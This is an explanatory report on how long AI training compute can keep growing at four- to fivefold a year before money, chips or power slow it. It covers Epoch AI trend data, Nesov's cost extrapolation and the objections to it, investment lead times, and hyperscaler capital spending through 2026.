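# How long AI progress can keep its pace before money, power or chips slow it, if AGI does not arrive first

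## The question and the quantities it turns on

Companies train an AI model by having computers adjust the billions of numbers inside it until its output fits an enormous body of text or scores well on set tasks. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. More training compute has so far gone together with more capable models, and developers have increased it very fast. Epoch AI, a research organization whose databases supply many of the public figures on the subject, estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models.

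The chips have improved much more slowly. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing speed as it did a year before, perhaps 1.5 times lately, so most of the growth in compute has come from spending more dollars. The dashboard shows the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion bill would pass $40 billion after three years and $500 billion after five. No economy grows at anything like that pace, so the growth of compute has to slow at some point, unless AI itself first makes the economy much larger. The open questions are when that will happen, whether money, electricity or chips will run short first, and how much more slowly models would then improve. "Slowdown" here means a lower growth rate, not a halt.

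### How steady the growth has been

"Four- to fivefold" summarizes several fits that differ somewhat. Among models that ranked in the ten largest on release, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, but that growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). The post-2018 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems with unusually large training runs; including them lowers it to 3.3. So compute growth at the frontier has probably slowed once already. Epoch tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small relative to the hardware then available, so researchers could scale up simply by using more of it, but that past about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters.

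The series is weakest at its recent end because the makers of closed models have released little data since early 2025. In mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year between the two models. Developers may well have done larger runs since Grok 4 without announcing their size.

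### Growth counted in dollars

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. It ties compute to money through an identity:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

On the dashboard's figures, spending grows 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures directly. Because growth factors multiply, their contributions are best compared in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which add. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Spending contributes about 0.54, roughly three quarters of the total, and price-performance contributes about 0.17.

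The close match is partly luck. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1), and 2.4 × 1.4 is only 3.4. The series cover different years and sets of models. Cottier and colleagues also counted amortized cost, which charges a run only for the part of the chips' working life that it uses.

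Estimates of price-performance growth also have weaknesses. Epoch AI divides the peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, and gets growth of 49% a year from 2023 through 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). Nearly all of that growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips and price-performance began roughly doubling each year. Before then, it grew 6% a year. The average over a longer period is similar, though. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, or growth of around 1.5-fold a year over nine years. These prices include the seller's profit. Google has its TPU v6e chips made for it and pays only its suppliers' price. At that price, they deliver nearly six times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, while the GB300 delivers 2.3 times that of the H100. Price-performance could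 therefore rise without any improvement in the chips if Nvidia's margin shrank.

With price-performance at 1.49, the identity gives a quick sense of what is at stake:

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (recent training costs) | 5.2-fold | 1.4 years |
| 1.7-fold (recent hyperscaler capex) | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| none | 1.5-fold | 5.8 years |

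Capex, or capital expenditure, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run the largest cloud data centers. The middle row provides a rough check on the method because it can be compared with Epoch's estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

The bottom row describes new purchases. Growth in the total stock of chips would slow more gradually. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then stopped growing, and no chips were retired, the total stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Its annual growth would then gradually approach 1.5-fold.

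### Growth counted in chips, speed and time

The same quantity has a physical version:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time

According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds, and each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Multiplying these figures gives 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run actually used 4 × 10²⁵, because chips in a large cluster never work at their rated speed all the time. In practice, the identity therefore needs a fourth factor, utilization, which was about 40% for this run.

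As of November 2026, the largest known data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If one training run used the whole site, with the same number format, utilization and 72-day duration as Llama's, it would perform 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times Grok 4's training compute. But SpaceXAI has agreed to rent part of the site to Anthropic.

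Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips used in training has grown 1.69-fold a year, speed per chip 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Together these multiply to 3.6-fold growth in training compute, below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, mainly because many models lack data on at least one factor. Training time can't usefully grow forever, because methods and hardware keep improving during a run, and a very long run ends up with a worse model than a shorter one that starts later. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects the trend to reach it around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Its study *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites reports that frontier runs have already settled at around two months. Once training time stops growing, keeping compute growth at 4.2-fold a year would require the number of chips to grow threefold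 each year instead of 1.7-fold.

Capex pays for the training system, meaning the chips, buildings and networks on which one frontier model can be trained. A longer run on the same system adds to the model's amortized cost but needs no new capex.

The capacity of different AI chips can be added up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, an omission that matters more for some work than for other work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

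The other unit is the gigawatt of electric power, the usual measure of a data center's size. An H100 with its share of servers, networking and cooling draws about 1,700 watts, so a gigawatt runs roughly 590,000 of them, and newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's capacity rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, while its computing power rose about 17-fold to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These gigawatt figures most likely cover only the computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, whereas utilities and builders often count the whole site. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion in upfront capital spending, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

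### One stock of chips, several uses

A developer divides its chips among four jobs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Experiments are the many smaller runs researchers use to find out what works. Serving, or inference, means running finished models for users. The first three jobs make up R&D compute.

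OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, on Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments. If experiments also took most of the R&D compute in 2025, the final training runs used less than a quarter of the total. A company with a similar split that cannot get more chips can therefore still enlarge its next flagship run by cutting experiments, which would set back later models somewhat, or by serving fewer users, which would lose some revenue.

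The industry as a whole has similar slack. *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it operates. With the compute for such runs growing four- to fivefold a year and capacity growing 2.3-fold, that share roughly doubles every year and passes a quarter in a little over three years. The leading companies' share of compute would also rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, they reach about 80% within five years. A limit on chip production could therefore have little effect on frontier training for some years. After that, the leading companies' compute could grow no faster than the total supply of chips.

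The four uses can also diverge for reasons unrelated to supply. Each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, recounts how OpenAI broke the pattern. Someone who tracked only pretraining would have recorded a sharp slowdown in 2025, even though OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled that year.

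### From compute to capability

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If compute grows fivefold and better methods triple what each operation achieves (a made-up figure), effective compute grows fifteenfold. Nobody observes the gain from methods directly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Dividing by 1.5 to remove the effect of cheaper chips leaves a gain of about 3- to 7-fold a year. But this is based on the price of running a model, not training one, and that price also falls when sellers accept thinner margins, so it is a rough guide at best.

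Algorithmic progress would partly offset a slowdown in compute growth, since methods can improve on a fixed stock of chips, but how much is far less clear. *AI in 2030* points to some evidence that new methods depend on growing compute, in which case algorithmic progress would slow as well.

One common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Horizons have lengthened as effective compute has grown, though how closely one follows the other is uncertain. The frontier of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared,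 against 6 points a year for models without that technique. Epoch's compute trend shows no matching acceleration, which is a reason for some caution about assuming a fixed link between compute and capability.

### What "absent AGI" excludes

All of this supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not arrive first. *AI in 2030* describes general intelligence as AI that can perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. For a question about limits on compute, it is more useful to take "no AGI" to mean that no AI system automates enough work to overcome those limits. This rules out AI that speeds up economic growth so much that investment can keep multiplying, and AI that does research so well that a shortage of chips no longer matters.

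There is a wide middle ground, with no sharp boundaries, between an ordinary profitable AI industry and AI that dramatically accelerates economic growth. Suppose AI products earned $1 trillion a year and their sellers put half of that into new data centers. At $38 billion per gigawatt, this would buy 13 gigawatts every year, about seven times all the capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Many people would not call such products AGI, but their revenue would have raised the funding limit considerably. Epoch AI argues that once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

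It is just as hard to tell how much AI has sped up AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026, but research need not speed up in proportion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. One small organization's workload is a narrow test, but the result suggests that AGI had not yet arrived.

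Assuming that AGI does not arrive first also changes the forecast. If AGI stays away for many years, extra compute has probably yielded less than investors had hoped, and they would be slower to pay for more of it. Extending today's spending trend and then adding "absent AGI" ignores this effect.

### Forced and chosen slowdowns

This report separates slowdowns forced by cost or shortages from those that people choose. *AI in 2030* groups investor sentiment with tight regulation, as changes in how society coordinates AI development, but the two can fall on different sides of this distinction. If investors withdraw because costs have exceeded the expected return, the slowdown is forced, just as it would be by a shortage of transformers or memory chips. A developer that doubts a model is safe might choose to stop training it, or a legislature might cap the size of training runs, even when money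 and chips are available. Evidence about budgets and factories helps predict forced slowdowns but is of very little use for predicting when anyone will choose to stop.

Shortages and deliberate pauses should leave different traces. A shortage of chips or power pushes up the price of renting a chip, which rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of funds should push that price down, because capacity would sit unused. A pause for safety shows up as a drop in one developer's training while its total capacity stays the same or shifts to serving users. Construction continues during the pause, so the developer can make up much of the lost compute afterwards. Some cases fit both categories. For example, US export controls on advanced chips are a political choice, but they act as a shortage for Chinese developers.

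## Extrapolating the cost of training systems

One way to estimate when a slowdown will come is to extrapolate the price of the largest training systems to the year when nobody could afford one. Vladimir Nesov (2025) did this in *Slowdown After 2028*, using public figures and rumors about three systems. He concluded that training compute could keep growing at its current pace until about 2028. Unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by around 2029, repeating the previous six years' growth would then take until roughly 2050. The calculation has few inputs, and the newest system was still under construction when he made it, so it can be checked against what has happened since.

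### Three systems, two years apart

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Two years later, the systems used for the frontier models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, had about 100,000 H100s. Nesov's example for 2026 is the site OpenAI's partners were building in Abilene, Texas, which was to hold 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He gives computing speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, and his figures for a single run assume 40% utilization and three and a half months of training.

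| Year | System | Total speed (FLOP per second) | Compute of one run (FLOP) | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | not estimated |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (extrapolated) | – | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |
| 2030 (extrapolated) | – | – | – | $770 billion |

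Total speed rises about 160-fold in four years between the first system and the third, or 3.55-fold a year. Cost rises about 5.5-fold between 2024 and 2026, or 2.35-fold a year. Better price-performance explains most of the gap between these growth rates. In 2024, each H100 cost about $45,000, including buildings and networks. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 on the same basis and is 2.5 times as fast, so the same speed as one H100 now costs $22,000. Price-performance therefore improved 1.42-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.39.

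If the pace holds for another two years, a training system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov calls borderline plausible. Two years after that, it would cost $770 billion, and he doubts anyone will build such a system unless AI has first crossed further capability thresholds.

These are prices for building a system. The amortized cost of a training run is far lower. If the equipment lasts four years, a run of three and a half months on a $140 billion system uses up about $10 billion of its value. Someone still has to raise the full $140 billion beforehand and find paying work for the system during the rest of its life.

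The cost trend rests on only two points, 2024 and 2026. The compute trend has three, and its growth slowed slightly, with speed rising 14-fold in the first two years and 11-fold in the next two. Independent data support the general pace, though. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* reports that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

### What happens when spending stops growing

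Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year on Nesov's figures. Growth falls from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to 0.15, so Nesov describes the later pace as 3.7 times slower.

On his figures, training systems become about 2,000 times faster from 2022 to 2028, an increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude. If price-performance grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the next 3.3 will take 22 years. The wait would still be 19 years at 1.49-fold growth a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, and 25 years at 1.35-fold.

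The date at which spending has to level off depends only weakly on how much investors are willing to pay. With costs growing 2.35-fold a year, doubling the limit from $140 billion to $280 billion per system delays the slowdown by only ten months. A four-year delay would require a limit 30 times as high. The extrapolation is therefore useful even though nobody knows the limit to within a factor of two.

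### The 2026 system as built

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, lists the site as operational with about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. This is close to Nesov's forecast from a year and a half earlier, which amounts to 1.1 million. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, Epoch's estimate implies about 408,000 Blackwells, the low end of his range. A newspaper report from Abilene, *La febbre per il data center più grande del mondo* (Molinari, 2026), also gives up to 400,000.

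Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* reports that two of the Stargate site's eight buildings were probably in full operation in September 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* still put the site at 250,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the planned capacity. After a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only 200 megawatts were running, Epoch moved its expected date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

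Abilene also cost more than Nesov expected. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion, against his $22–28 billion. With that figure in the extrapolation, cost grows 2.6-fold a year instead of 2.35-fold, reaching roughly $215 billion in 2028 and $1.5 trillion in 2030. Price-performance would then have improved only 1.2-fold a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems. These revised figures are tentative, because the two cost estimates may not cover the same items. By contrast, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents for $53 billion at a campus 20 kilometers from Abilene, which is less than half of Abilene's cost per unit of computing. Because a trend based on two construction projects can vary this much, Nesov's dollar figures for 2028 and 2030 deserve an error margin of at least a factor of two.

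No developer has announced training a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at Abilene. The site reached its full size in the autumn, so a developer could hardly have finished such a run there by then.

The extrapolation looks less secure for 2028, when it implies a system of about 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects a third of that, 5.1 million, at the site in the last quarter of 2028. Growth from Abilene to New Mexico would be fivefold in two years, or 2.2-fold a year. Other companies may build larger sites, and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend when the Meta Hyperion and QTS Cedar Rapids sites are complete.

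### Nesov's revisions

In the discussion under his post, Nesov was already unsure about 5-gigawatt sites for 2028. He wrote that there was too little talk of them and that 2 gigawatts looked more likely. In later comments, he expected the models of 2028 to 2030 to be based on 2-gigawatt systems, with about 900 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. He now expected the level that the old trend would have reached in 2028 to arrive around 2030.

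After that he expected compute to grow little faster than price-performance, with one exception. An AI company earning about a trillion dollars a year could pay for one more 11- to 14-fold increase, like those the industry made every two years between 2022 and 2026. Chip factories would need several years to supply the chips, so a single system of that size might not exist until the mid-2030s.

In 2026 he published a more detailed set of estimates, in a post about how large models could become. His starting point there was hardware for serving users, because a model too big for the memory of the available machines is slow and expensive to run. On the way he estimated the pretraining compute available for each year's models, now assuming 8-bit arithmetic and three months of training:

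| Year of the model | Power of the training system | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 gigawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 gigawatts | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 gigawatts | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

The 2026 figure is a third of what he had given for that year's system, partly because he now goes by the year a model is released instead of the year its hardware is installed. A model released in 2026 trains mostly on hardware installed by the end of 2025. Compute grows about 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, or 3.9-fold a year, and 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, or 2.2-fold a year. This slowdown is much milder than a drop to 1.4-fold a year.

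The two posts are hard to reconcile on cost. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, an 11-gigawatt training system would cost about $420 billion, three times the level at which spending stops in the 2025 post. For the years after 2027, Nesov based each company's total capacity on a forecast of worldwide AI compute by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and got 40 gigawatts per leading company at the end of 2030. The newer estimates are therefore based on what the industry might supply, without checking whether anyone can afford it.

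### Objections to the 22 years

Several readers accepted that growth would slow but thought that Nesov had made the later pace too low. One of them broke training compute down by physical supply instead of money:

training compute = speed per area of chip × chip area produced × share of chips in the run × training time

For the three years from 2025, this reader expected speed per area to grow 1.35-fold a year, production 1.65-fold, and the share of chips that goes into one run 1.5-fold. Together these give about 3.3-fold a year, near Nesov's 3.55 despite a quite different method. Two of the three factors then run into limits. The share of chips used in one run cannot exceed 100%. Production had been growing fast because AI chips took up only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and could expand into the rest. Once AI chips fill that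 capacity, further growth requires new factories. For the long run, the reader guessed that production would grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per area 1.2-fold, which together give 1.56-fold.

Nesov reached nearly the same number by extrapolating investment. The largest investment projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest cloud companies could each spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the leading AI companies of 2050 outspend those of the late 2020s by a similar factor, spending grows about 1.1-fold a year and compute about 1.54-fold. The second 2,000-fold increase then arrives around 2045 rather than 2050. Nesov thought a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, was more likely than smooth growth.

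Other objections concern one-time gains. If demand stopped growing, competition would probably reduce Nvidia's profit margin, so a fixed budget would buy more chips. Nesov calculated an upper bound on the savings by cutting the price of H100 servers by 90%, which lowers the total cost of a system by 62%. A 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. A later reply in the same discussion put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of a data center's cost, so eliminating it would save less than one year. If the savings come before 2029, they also speed up the fast period of growth and make the later slowdown look sharper.

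Lower number precision offers a larger gain. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and the 2025 extrapolation is based entirely on 16-bit operations. On Blackwell chips, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed. On Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, Nesov puts the gain at 4.4-fold. Researchers reported in 2025 that a model trained mostly in a 4-bit format, with a final phase in 16-bit, predicted text as well as one trained in 16-bit throughout. If that works for the largest models, it could raise price-performance to about four times its trend by 2027 or 2028. At the trend rate of 1.4-fold a year, a fourfold gain would take about four years. There isn't much room below 4 bits for another gain of this kind, and trying a new format on a flagship run is risky.

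One objection is that the slowdown could be deeper. Sustaining the gains in chip efficiency has required ever-larger research budgets, which chipmakers fund from sales. If spending on AI chips levels off, those budgets might too, and price-performance growth could fall well below 1.4. Nesov replied that the trend had lasted for decades even though it was always hard to predict what would sustain it next. He added that research paid for by the boom of the 2020s might produce results only in the 2030s. Both arguments are plausible, and a few years of rapid spending are too short a record to decide between them.

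Slower growth in compute would also take time to show up in AI progress. Developers need a while to learn to use much larger systems, and algorithmic progress would fade only gradually. One reply estimated that if compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. The same reader guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its rate. (Nesov's post also predicts a shortage of training text and doubts about reinforcement learning, which belong with the evidence on scaling.)

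### Why investors move in steps

Arithmetic like Nesov's can show when a trend becomes implausible, but not what investors will do before then. They might stop well short of $140 billion, or pay more than anyone now thinks sensible. In a 2025 piece for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho tried to address this with an argument about how people invest under uncertainty.

If investors were sure that more compute would pay, they should build an enormous amount of it at once. GATE, an economic model of AI investment, puts the optimal sum at $25 trillion today, a result that Edelman and Ho call dubious. In practice, a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much as the present system, and nobody knows what it would earn. A cautious investor instead pays for a tenfold expansion, waits for the resulting product to reach customers, and then decides about the next one. The speed of growth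 therefore depends on how long each round takes, and rounds get longer as they get bigger:

| What the company has to do | Size of its compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
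| Have chipmakers upgrade factories | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have them build a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A cloud provider can make a few hundred chips available within days. A company that needs tens of thousands has to order them from Nvidia, which takes months. Beyond that, it needs buildings, then power, and finally chips from factories that do not yet exist. Edelman and Ho summarize the table by saying that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly one year of lead time.

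Edelman and Ho apply this rule to OpenAI, whose compute they valued at more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer lead times, it reaches that value around 2035, and average growth falls to about 1.5-fold a year. The delay is five years because Edelman and Ho let delays accumulate, with each round waiting for the one before it. If the rule postponed only the final step, the delay would be under two years, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude. They also say the effect may be weaker, adding only four months per tenfold step. If the total delay shrank in proportion, the date would be about 2032.

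The argument concerns a company's whole stock of chips. Edelman and Ho thought a developer could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another one or two years by giving its largest run a bigger share of that stock. They also named ways to reduce delays. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, governments can speed projects up, and better tests of a model's economic value could let investors judge it before customers use it.

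### Lead times since 2025

Data centers have been built faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years. When Edelman and Ho wrote, the expected date for Meta's Hyperion was late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI later projected late 2027 or early 2028. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, increased the power draw of its installed AI chips from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026, according to a company filing cited in Heffernan's *SpaceX*.

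Abilene fits the table better. Construction began in 2024 and the eighth building came into use in late 2026, so the full $31 billion site took more than two years. But the first two buildings were working in September 2025, and OpenAI could learn from those while the builders finished the rest. For an investor waiting for evidence, the time to the first working building matters more than the time to the last. Building in phases is probably the main reason size has added less delay than Edelman and Ho expected.

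Their account of investors has proved more accurate than their timings. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the financing for OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio. Earlier reports had mentioned a guarantee of $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 5% on the news. The final agreement covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia can decide later whether to extend it to the full 8. Lilly thinks the smaller commitment was probably a response to investors' objections.

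The same campus shows how much planned spending has grown since 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, its 8 gigawatts would cost about $300 billion. Edelman and Ho expected companies spending that much to wait four or five years for new chip factories, yet the Ohio site is due to open in phases from 2028. An early phase doesn't prove that the chips for the whole site will arrive on time, and no data center built so far is large enough to test the bottom row of the table.

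The starting point of their extrapolation also looks low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which would cost about $70 billion to build at Epoch AI's typical price. Edelman and Ho seem to have based their $15 billion on OpenAI's annual compute spending, which is much less than the value of the chips it uses because it rents most of them. If OpenAI's capacity was worth $70 billion at the end of 2025 and grows 2.2-fold a year, its value passes a trillion dollars in 2029, before any allowance for lead times. The low starting value and the quicker construction make 2035 look too late for a company that can still raise the money. Edelman and Ho's broader claim, that investors will want to see returns before each big step, doesn't depend on the date.

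### How long a run can last

A developer that cannot afford more chips can train for longer on those it has, up to Epoch AI's limit of about nine months. That figure comes from a short calculation. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, a run that starts *L* years before that date, with the chips and methods of its first day, delivers effective compute proportional to

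*L* × *g*^(−*L*)

which is largest when *L* = 1 / ln *g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress is threefold a year and that price-performance grows 1.35-fold. Then *g* is about 4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because algorithmic progress could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold.

Epoch AI's projection that training runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around 2027 assumes that they keep getting about 1.4 times longer each year. If reports of two-month frontier runs are right, developers stopped well short of that limit, and extending a run to 8.6 months would raise its compute about fourfold without new chips. If runs last three and a half months, as Nesov assumes, the gain would be 2.5-fold.

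The limit on run length depends on how fast chips and methods improve, so a slowdown would lengthen the best run. If better methods brought gains of 1.5-fold a year and better chips 1.4-fold, the formula would give about 16 months. Nesov also expects runs to grow longer once systems grow more slowly. But a company couldn't use a system to serve users or test new ideas while it was tied up in a single run for more than a year.

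### How many orders of magnitude remain

The following table extrapolates from assumed growth rates and is not a forecast. It starts from the Abilene system at the end of 2026, at a cost of $31 billion, and assumes that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year throughout. The trend case uses Nesov's figure of 2.35-fold annual growth in spending, and the slow case uses his figure of 1.1-fold.

| Spending on a training system after 2026 | Orders of magnitude gained by 2028 | By 2030 | By 2036 | Cost of the 2030 system |
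|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | $31 billion |
| Growing 10% a year | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | $46 billion |
| On trend to 2028, then flat | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | $170 billion |
| On trend throughout | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 | $950 billion |

In the last row, the 2036 system would cost about $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. The choice between flat and on-trend spending makes a difference of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about five, by 2028 and a factor of 30 by 2030.

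One-time gains would add to this. Lengthening training runs from 3.5 to 8.6 months adds 0.4 orders of magnitude, lower profit margins on chips add between 0.1 and 0.4, and 4-bit training might add 0.6. Together they add between 1.1 and 1.4, though this probably counts some gains twice, because similar gains helped produce the 1.4-fold trend. Even with all of them, training compute would take until 2036 to grow as much under flat spending as it would in five or six years on the present trend.

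## Company accounts: AI investment and how it is financed

How long spending on training systems can keep growing depends on the companies that pay for them. The largest of these publish their capital expenditure every quarter, and their accounts show how much of it comes from their own earnings and how much from lenders and new shareholders. The accounts also record what the companies have promised to spend, but they can't show whether the investment will be profitable.

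### Spending from 2024 to 2027

Capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon has so far been accelerating. The four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) puts their average growth that year at 60%, which implies very roughly $255 billion in 2024. The midpoints of their latest plans for 2026 add up to $730 billion, 78% more than in 2025.

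The companies updated those plans with their third-quarter results in October 2026. Amazon's capex that quarter was $77.3 billion, about $20 billion above analysts' estimates, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). It still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 and expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet also expects a significant increase in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Meta raised the low end of its 2026 range by $5 billion, to $135 billion, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026).

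Only Microsoft lowered its plan, from $175 billion to $170 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) attributes the cut to delays by suppliers of rented computing capacity, and Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. The quarterly figures fit a $170 billion total for calendar 2026 much better than one for the fiscal year ending in June 2027, the period some news reports give. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion in the first quarter and expected to spend $40 billion in the second, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). It then spent $45.2 billion in the third and expects to spend more than $50 billion in the fourth.

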